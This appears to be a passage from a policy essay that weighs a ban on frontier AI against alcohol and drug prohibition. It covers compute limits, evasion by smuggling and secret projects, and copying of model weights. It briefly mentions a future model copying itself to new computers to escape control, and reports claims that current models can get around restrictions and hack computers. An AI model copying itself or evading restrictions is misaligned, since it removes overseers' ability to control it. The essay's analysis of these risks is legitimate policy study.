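The delay is shorter if algorithms improve faster, and estimates of the rate of improvement differ greatly. The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and leaves out improvements to later stages of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about twentyfold for the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200.

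| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay if the price doubles | Delay if the price rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (half as fast as threefold) | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 9 months |

Nvidia's best servers recently cost about 5.5 times as much in China as in the United States. A markup of that size would delay a developer by about 19 months at the threefold rate, or nine months at the tenfold rate. Chips also improve, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combining this with the threefold rate cuts the delay to 6.1 months if the price doubles and 1.7 years if it rises to ten times its original level.

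The treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would lose its effect in the same way. After about 5.9 years at the threefold rate, or 2.8 years at the tenfold rate, 16 H100s could train a model that takes 10,000 today, in the same amount of time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts could keep lowering the threshold. But inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

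### Would a ban also slow algorithmic progress?

Part of the measured progress may depend on the large training runs that a ban would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the best ideas work mainly at large scale, developers limited to small runs will gain much less from them. However, the study's experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so its findings about frontier models, which use at least 100,000 times as many, are extrapolations.

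Epoch AI explains that better data also accounts for much of the progress. Developers can save a lot of compute by training a small model on the output of a larger one. In one early example, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger one's ability while using 3 percent of the compute. Under a ban, illegal developers could still train on the output of existing models, but they would have no newer frontier models to copy. The fast rate in MIRI's estimate describes how quickly followers catch up with abilities that others have already reached, so it may overstate how fast a hidden project could move beyond the present frontier.

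Limits on compute would still leave room for a lot of research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

That count treats every innovation equally, and a few of them may have produced most of the gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Compute requirements are also rising, and if the trend in Barnett's data continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A limit on compute may therefore slow research more in the future than it would have in the past.

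Because limits on compute may not be enough, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only known methods. If the research ban halved the speed of algorithmic progress, doubling the price would delay the developer in the illustration by 15 months instead of 7.6. If it stopped algorithmic progress and only chips kept improving, the delay would be 2.6 years for a doubled price and 8.8 years for a tenfold price.

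A single discovery could still undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Small groups can also do theoretical work without buying anything that inspectors would notice.

The research ban has another weakness. Barnett's 2026 paper warns that restrictions on human researchers would become far less effective if AI systems could do the research. The sponsors of the American bill have said that today's models can automate AI research. If they are right, inspectors would also have to watch how people use existing models, which is much harder than watching training because a model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few.

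### Illustration 2: how likely is at least one success?

Suppose five groups are trying to build superintelligence, and each has a 10 percent chance of success over the next few years, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. If a ban cuts each group's chance to 3.5 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 - 0.965^5, or 16 percent.

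This hypothetical ban reduces each group's chance of success by 65 percent, but Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking in the later years of Prohibition was only 30 to 40 percent lower than before it. If the AI ban reduced each group's chance by 35 percent instead, each would have a 6.5 percent chance of success, and there would be a 29 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

A partial reduction in drinking counts as success because much of alcohol's harm builds up drink by drink. If a third of drinkers stop, many of them will avoid cirrhosis whatever the others do. Scher and colleagues, however, believe that anyone who built superintelligence would threaten everyone. If they are right, the people who obeyed the ban would be no safer than anyone else once a single group succeeded.

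The partial ban still has value, because cutting the chance from 41 to 16 percent reduces the expected harm by about 60 percent. But if the groups keep trying, with the same chance in each period, the chance that at least one has succeeded is back to about 41 percent after three periods under the ban. The ban has then delayed this level of risk by two periods, and the value of that delay depends on whether researchers have used it to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

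The calculation also assumes that the groups' chances are independent, which is doubtful. The groups may all succeed or all fail, depending on whether current methods are good enough. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 10 percent with either five groups or one, so a ban that stopped four of them would not reduce it.

Becker and colleagues show that when enforcement is costly, it is more efficient to target marginal producers, who barely cover their costs and leave the market easily. That makes sense for drugs, where the aim is to reduce the total amount sold. But to prevent superintelligence, the authorities would have to stop the strongest groups, which have the most money and the best chance of success.

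A tax on training runs would be a poor substitute for a ban for the same reason. In Becker and colleagues' model, a tax can reduce drug use more cheaply than a ban when demand is inelastic, but the developers most determined to build superintelligence would pay a tax on training runs.

### Would a ban do more good than harm?

When demand is inelastic, Becker and colleagues' condition for punishing producers is that the product has negative social value. For superintelligence, the value has to be an expected one, because nobody knows what would happen. Suppose it would bring a benefit B if it went well and a loss L if it went badly, and that the probability of it going badly is p. The expected value is negative when

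pL > (1 - p)B

For preventing superintelligence to be worthwhile, L has to be more than 19 times as large as B at a 5 percent risk of extinction, and more than 99 times as large at 1 percent. Someone who thinks human extinction would be thousands of times worse than superintelligence would be good will want to prevent superintelligence even at a risk of 0.1 percent. Someone who expects it to cure most diseases and thinks extinction almost impossible will see a ban as an enormous loss. The two sides disagree far more about the risk than about economics. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes extinction as the expected result.

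A ban on frontier AI as a whole is harder to justify, because most frontier models would never become superintelligent. Suppose a new model would be worth $50 billion to society and would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Banning it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would do more than $50 trillion of damage, roughly half of what the world produces in a year. Human extinction would do far more damage than that. But if the model raised the chance by only 0.001 percentage points, the damage would have to exceed $5,000 trillion. Nobody can reliably measure how much risk a particular model adds.

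The costs of enforcing an AI ban would also differ from those of a drug ban. In Becker and colleagues' model, part of the cost of enforcement grows with the number of offenders the government must catch and punish. That part would be small for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Becker and colleagues also find that a ban increases what producers spend, but this applies only while the illegal trade continues. If the companies stopped large training runs, they would spend nothing on evading the police. The main drawbacks of the ban would be the expense of inspections, the loss of useful systems that would otherwise have been built, and perhaps the risk of war with a country that refused to comply.

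### Would this prevent a new market or suppress an old one?

Superintelligence has no sellers or users yet, so a ban on it would have the advantage that Caulkins and Reuter see in acting before a drug becomes popular. The draft treaty would also let people keep using existing models, so ordinary users would have no immediate need for an illegal supplier, unlike beer drinkers when Prohibition began in 1920.

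For the companies, however, the treaty would shut down an established business. They could not train another model as large as the ones they already sell, and investors have paid for data centres expecting larger models. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. Customers are also used to regular improvements and would still want better models. Their demand would grow if illegal or foreign developers offered something more useful than the legal models.

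Waiting would make the task harder. Barnett classifies possible setbacks by how easily governments could reverse them. Losing track of existing chips would be difficult to recover from. Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, because people can copy algorithms and models. These setbacks resemble the tipping points in models of drug use. Drug researchers can at least use earlier drugs to estimate where a tipping point lies, but Barnett thinks governments may learn where the limit was for AI only after passing it.

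## Would a ban on frontier AI create a black market and more dangerous systems?

A ban on frontier AI would probably create a smaller and less violent black market than Prohibition or the drug laws did. Corruption would be harder to avoid, because the few developers able to break the ban would have billions of dollars at stake. A ban could also leave the most advanced work to secret projects that no outsider tests. Whether that would make AI more dangerous overall depends largely on how dangerous AI companies' legal work already is.

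### Violence and corruption

An illegal AI trade would lack most of the causes of drug violence. Drug dealers fight over street corners, and when the police arrest one dealer, others fight over the vacant territory. A developer who sells access to a model over the internet has no territory to defend, and few people could gather enough chips to compete. China's trade in smuggled chips seems to involve more fraud than violence, although a $3 million server is an obvious target for robbers.

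Violence between countries is a more serious possibility. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which countries sabotage any rival that seeks sole dominance in AI. Barnett thinks enforcing a global ban might, in extreme cases, require military force. If enforcement added a 1 percent chance of a war that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths. That equals about 18 years of the extra homicides that Jacks and colleagues' 2020 estimate implies for cities that stayed dry.

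Countries might also attack each other's AI projects if there were no ban, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rapid advances in AI could make a war between great powers more likely. A ban might therefore reduce the risk of war if the main powers agreed on it, but might increase that risk if they tried to impose it on an unwilling country.

Corruption would be a problem because large sums would depend on a few officials' decisions. A server with eight B300 chips costs about $2.45 million more in China than in the United States. A developer buying 10,000 of these chips, or 1,250 servers, would pay about $3.1 billion above the American price. An official who could let the chips through would save the developer most of that sum, so even a $30 million bribe would look cheap, though it is far more than the $250,000 that the bootlegger George Remus admitted paying.

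An AI ban would have far fewer inspectors than Prohibition had agents, so governments could afford to pay them well and watch them closely. Under a treaty between rivals, each side's inspectors would also have good reason to expose the other's cheating.

Companies could also try to weaken the ban legally. Barnett expects them to lobby against restrictions as they grow richer, and mentions one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Prohibition exempted prescription whiskey and communion wine. A national security exemption from an AI ban would do much more damage, because the military could keep building the systems that the ban's supporters fear most.

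### How large would the illegal profits be?

Illegal sellers make less money when more customers find the legal product good enough. South Carolina's state liquor shops had high prices and a poor selection, which left plenty of customers for illegal sellers. Legal AI should be a better substitute, because Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep using existing models. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, includes the claim that even AI frozen at today's level would change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years.

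Some proposals would leave users with more than that. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill's permanent ban but likes a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let companies keep developing narrow tools, and models well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build more advanced systems after showing an independent authority that those systems were under control.

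*AI 2040*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, goes further and has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Legal AI would keep improving up to a limit that both countries raised together, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario. Users would then have less reason to look for an illegal model than under a complete freeze.

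Illegal developers would also struggle to make money from a model because customers could copy it. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on an illegal training run and plans to sell the weights to 100 customers for $5 million each. The first customer could resell copies for $1 million, and the next could undercut that price. The developer could not sue them as a legal software company could. The developer could keep the weights and sell only the use of the model, but would need to keep many chips running and let customers know where to find the service. Businesses that deal openly with banks, auditors and regulators would be reluctant to use it.

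The people most likely to pay for illegal frontier AI are therefore those who want to use it themselves, such as governments, rather than sellers hoping for a mass market.

Smugglers could still profit from chips. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* argues that the American restrictions enrich smugglers and middlemen at the expense of American chip designers. The prices of B300 servers in China support the claim that smugglers and middlemen profit. But many buyers in China want the chips for ordinary business. Under a worldwide ban on frontier training, they could run existing models legally in monitored data centres, so fewer would need a smuggler.

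### Why is a finished model so hard to control?

A ban can make training much more expensive, but it has almost no effect on the cost of copying a model, which would stay close to zero even if it rose tenfold. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

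Seizing copies of an AI model would achieve much less than seizing drugs does. When police seize cocaine, traffickers have to buy more from South America. But if police seized 990 of 1,000 copies of a model, someone with one of the other ten could replace them all by the next day. Sanders and Casar's proposed bill would punish possession, and Reason points out that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. These penalties might persuade companies to delete their copies, but police would have no hope of finding every hard drive that held one.

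Governments could not be sure that even a cooperative developer had deleted a model. Training spreads many copies across different chips and saves intermediate versions. The developer might secretly keep one, and other countries would have no way to check. Barnett calls proof of deletion an unsolved problem.

Running the model still takes chips, but the draft treaty would let people keep enough of them. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. Together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory (80 each), just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. The limit would still prevent a large illegal business, because 16 chips could not serve millions of customers, but it would do little to stop a few people who wanted to use the model for a single attack.

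Controls therefore work best before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. A future model might also copy itself to new computers without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to stop such a system, and doubts that even this would be enough.

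Better security could make theft harder. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's plan would keep advanced models in data centres with internet connections so slow that sending out the weights would take decades. But if sending a one-terabyte model is to take 20 years, the connection can carry only about 13 kilobits per second, which is slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. At roughly 32 bits per token, that is about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps 80 people reading answers at once. The method therefore suits a research site far better than a business with millions of customers.

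Illegal copies of an AI model could also have been altered, much as some bootleg gin was contaminated with methanol. A user has no reliable way to tell, unless a company released the model before the ban and published a digital fingerprint that the user can compare with the file's own. A matching fingerprint from an illegal developer shows only that the file is the one the developer meant to send. Methanol mainly harmed the people who drank it, but an AI model without safeguards may mainly endanger other people, so its buyers have less reason to be careful.

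### The case that a ban would make AI more dangerous

Many opponents expect a ban to move AI development somewhere worse. The physicist and former US energy official Steven Koonin makes this case in detail in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He argues that open democracies would obey an international agreement while secretive governments could ignore it, so it would restrain the competitors of the countries that cause the most concern. Supervisors have power over banks because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its models.

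Daniel Castro of ITIF also opposes a ban. He argues that it would drive research underground or to less trustworthy governments, according to Inside Telecom's summary of his case, *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) says he would prefer incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

Some countries might compete to attract banned work. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, compares them with tax havens, which survive because they profit from other countries' taxes. Countries would be more tempted to allow the banned work if AI could make them far richer than low taxes could. But an AI haven would need tens of thousands of chips from the few companies that make them, whereas a tax haven needs little more than favourable laws and some banks.

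Secret work would also escape outside testing. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reports. METR could not have published such an estimate about a secret military project. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on a survey of experts, lists arguments against a moratorium on creating AI systems that might have experiences of their own. One is the risk that underground developers would follow lower safety standards.

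Critics made similar arguments in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. They warned that the least careful researchers would move to countries without a pause. They also argued that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on the newest models, so a pause would leave them studying old ones. This argument is weaker now, because today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and researchers have had little time to study them.

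In online debates about AI safety, some opponents of limits on compute compare them with the drug war. They argue that the leading companies rely on enormous numbers of chips and neglect better software, so a ban would encourage people to find methods that need few chips. They also argue that governments can easily watch a handful of large companies, much as they regulate drug manufacturers, but would have far more trouble finding every small group trying to improve an open model. These opponents accept that a strict ban would delay dangerous systems somewhat, but doubt that it would reduce the overall risk.

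### Would secret projects get far?

Supporters reply that a secret project would be short of staff, customers and money. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier, so others would probably notice if a government recruited many of the best. A secret project also could not sell its models to the public to pay for new ones, whereas legal companies can pay for their compute with money from customers and investors.

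Koonin's contrary claim, that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build capable AI, is true of small models. His example has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. It is weak evidence about training frontier models.

A government could evade a ban more successfully than a private group. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China used the other 1.5 percent for a secret project, the group expects it to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a Chinese government that began diverting chips a year before the agreement could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating.

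Even that small share could be a lot of compute. The group's median estimate at one point was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is nearly as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A secret project could also use any improved methods that legal researchers published. If those methods needed much less compute, the wait might be far shorter than a decade.

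Kokotajlo says in his interview that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal projects, but this is true only while the legal projects keep advancing. Under a complete freeze, a secret project advancing at even a tenth of the pre-freeze speed would eventually overtake them. The AI Futures Project's plan avoids this by letting legal AI improve, but this also gives more people access to increasingly powerful systems.

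The plan also lets legal compute grow, which keeps the secret project's share small but leaves both countries with huge numbers of chips if the agreement fails. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that a critic compared this extra compute to dry tinder. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* ranks a breakdown of the agreement as a bigger risk than secret projects, and recommends preparing ways to destroy the chips if that happens. Arms agreements do break down. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades.

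The harm from driving AI work underground also depends on how safe the legal companies are. Sanders and Casar say that today's models can get around restrictions and hack into computers. Koonin, who opposes their approach, agrees that frontier systems do things their builders don't fully understand. Outside testing is also less thorough than opponents of a ban sometimes imply. Laws in California and New York require some openness about safety, but the federal scheme for sharing models with government evaluators, created in June 2026, is voluntary. Koonin thinks that requiring safety tests before release is unlikely to work. If he is right, the public would lose less protection when work moved underground.

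### Does the iron law apply to AI?

According to the iron law of prohibition, stricter enforcement leads to stronger products. This fits alcohol best because spirits are less bulky to smuggle than beer for the same amount of alcohol. Model weights can be moved with almost no effort, so having to smuggle them would not be a reason to make them smaller or more powerful.

The closest equivalent to bulk in AI is the number of chips a training run needs. If a ban makes each chip expensive and risky to obtain, developers have more reason to find methods that reach the same level of ability with fewer chips.

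| | Chips | Spending on research | Total with chips at $34,000 | Total with chips at 5.5 times that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 10,000 | $100 million | $440 million | $1.97 billion |
| Better methods | 1,000 | $500 million | $534 million | $687 million |

At the normal price of chips, using more of them is cheaper than using better methods, but better methods become cheaper once a ban raises that price by about 31 percent. Changing to better methods would be like the switch from beer to whiskey during Prohibition, and Chinese companies that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips already have a reason to do it.

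Unlike whiskey, a model trained with a tenth of the chips is no more powerful than one trained with the full number. The danger is that more people can afford to build it, or that someone with the original number of chips can build a stronger one.

Legal developers also have strong reasons to save compute, because it is their largest cost and any saving lets them train a better model with the same chips. A ban would increase the incentive to save compute for those who continued, but it would also remove most of the people doing this work. If 10,000 legal researchers spend a fifth of their time on saving compute, they do the work of 2,000 full-time researchers. If a ban left 200 illegal researchers who worked on nothing else, the total effort would fall by 90 percent.

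The remaining researchers would explore different designs, though. A large company has little reason to gamble on an unfamiliar design when its current one keeps improving, but someone with few chips may have no better option. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if a design that needed far less compute succeeded. An article in Persuasion that argues for government action warns that within a few years, building superintelligence might take too few resources for anyone to monitor. Smaller groups, including terrorists, might then be able to build it. The article treats this possibility as a reason to act soon, but the possibility also suggests that a ban might not work for long.

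Drug penalties based on weight give traffickers a reason to switch from heroin to fentanyl. The draft treaty similarly limits the number of operations used in training, which is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it run for longer on each problem, as current reasoning models do. A limit on training doesn't count that computation, so developers would have good reason to rely on it more. Barnett says governments might then need to monitor how people run models, although this would be easier if dangerous uses needed large data centres that inspectors already watched.

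### When would a ban increase the risk?

A ban can make superintelligence less likely and still increase the overall risk if the people who build it despite the ban are much less careful. The table uses assumed figures for the next ten years to show how much the ban's effect on risk depends on how dangerous legal development is.

| | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster if they do | Overall risk |
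|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous legal work, no ban | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| The same, with a global ban | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Fairly safe legal work, no ban | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| The same, with a global ban | 15% | 20% | 3% |

In both cases, the ban cuts the chance that someone builds superintelligence from 50 to 15 percent, so it increases the overall risk only if illegal development is more than 3.3 times as dangerous as legal development. Someone who thinks legal companies have a 2 percent chance of causing disaster can easily believe that a secret project would be ten times as dangerous. But if legal development has more than a 30 percent chance of causing disaster, the ban cannot increase the risk, because no project can have more than a 100 percent chance. This helps explain why people who are very worried about AI are unconvinced by the argument that a ban would drive development underground,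 while others find it decisive.

The argument is strongest against a ban in one country. Suppose foreign companies continued after an American ban, so the chance that anyone built superintelligence fell only from 50 to 45 percent. If the chance that superintelligence, once built, caused a disaster rose from 20 to 25 percent, the overall risk would rise from 10 to about 11 percent. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence share this concern. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a statement for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres partly because developers could still build dangerous AI abroad or in existing data centres.
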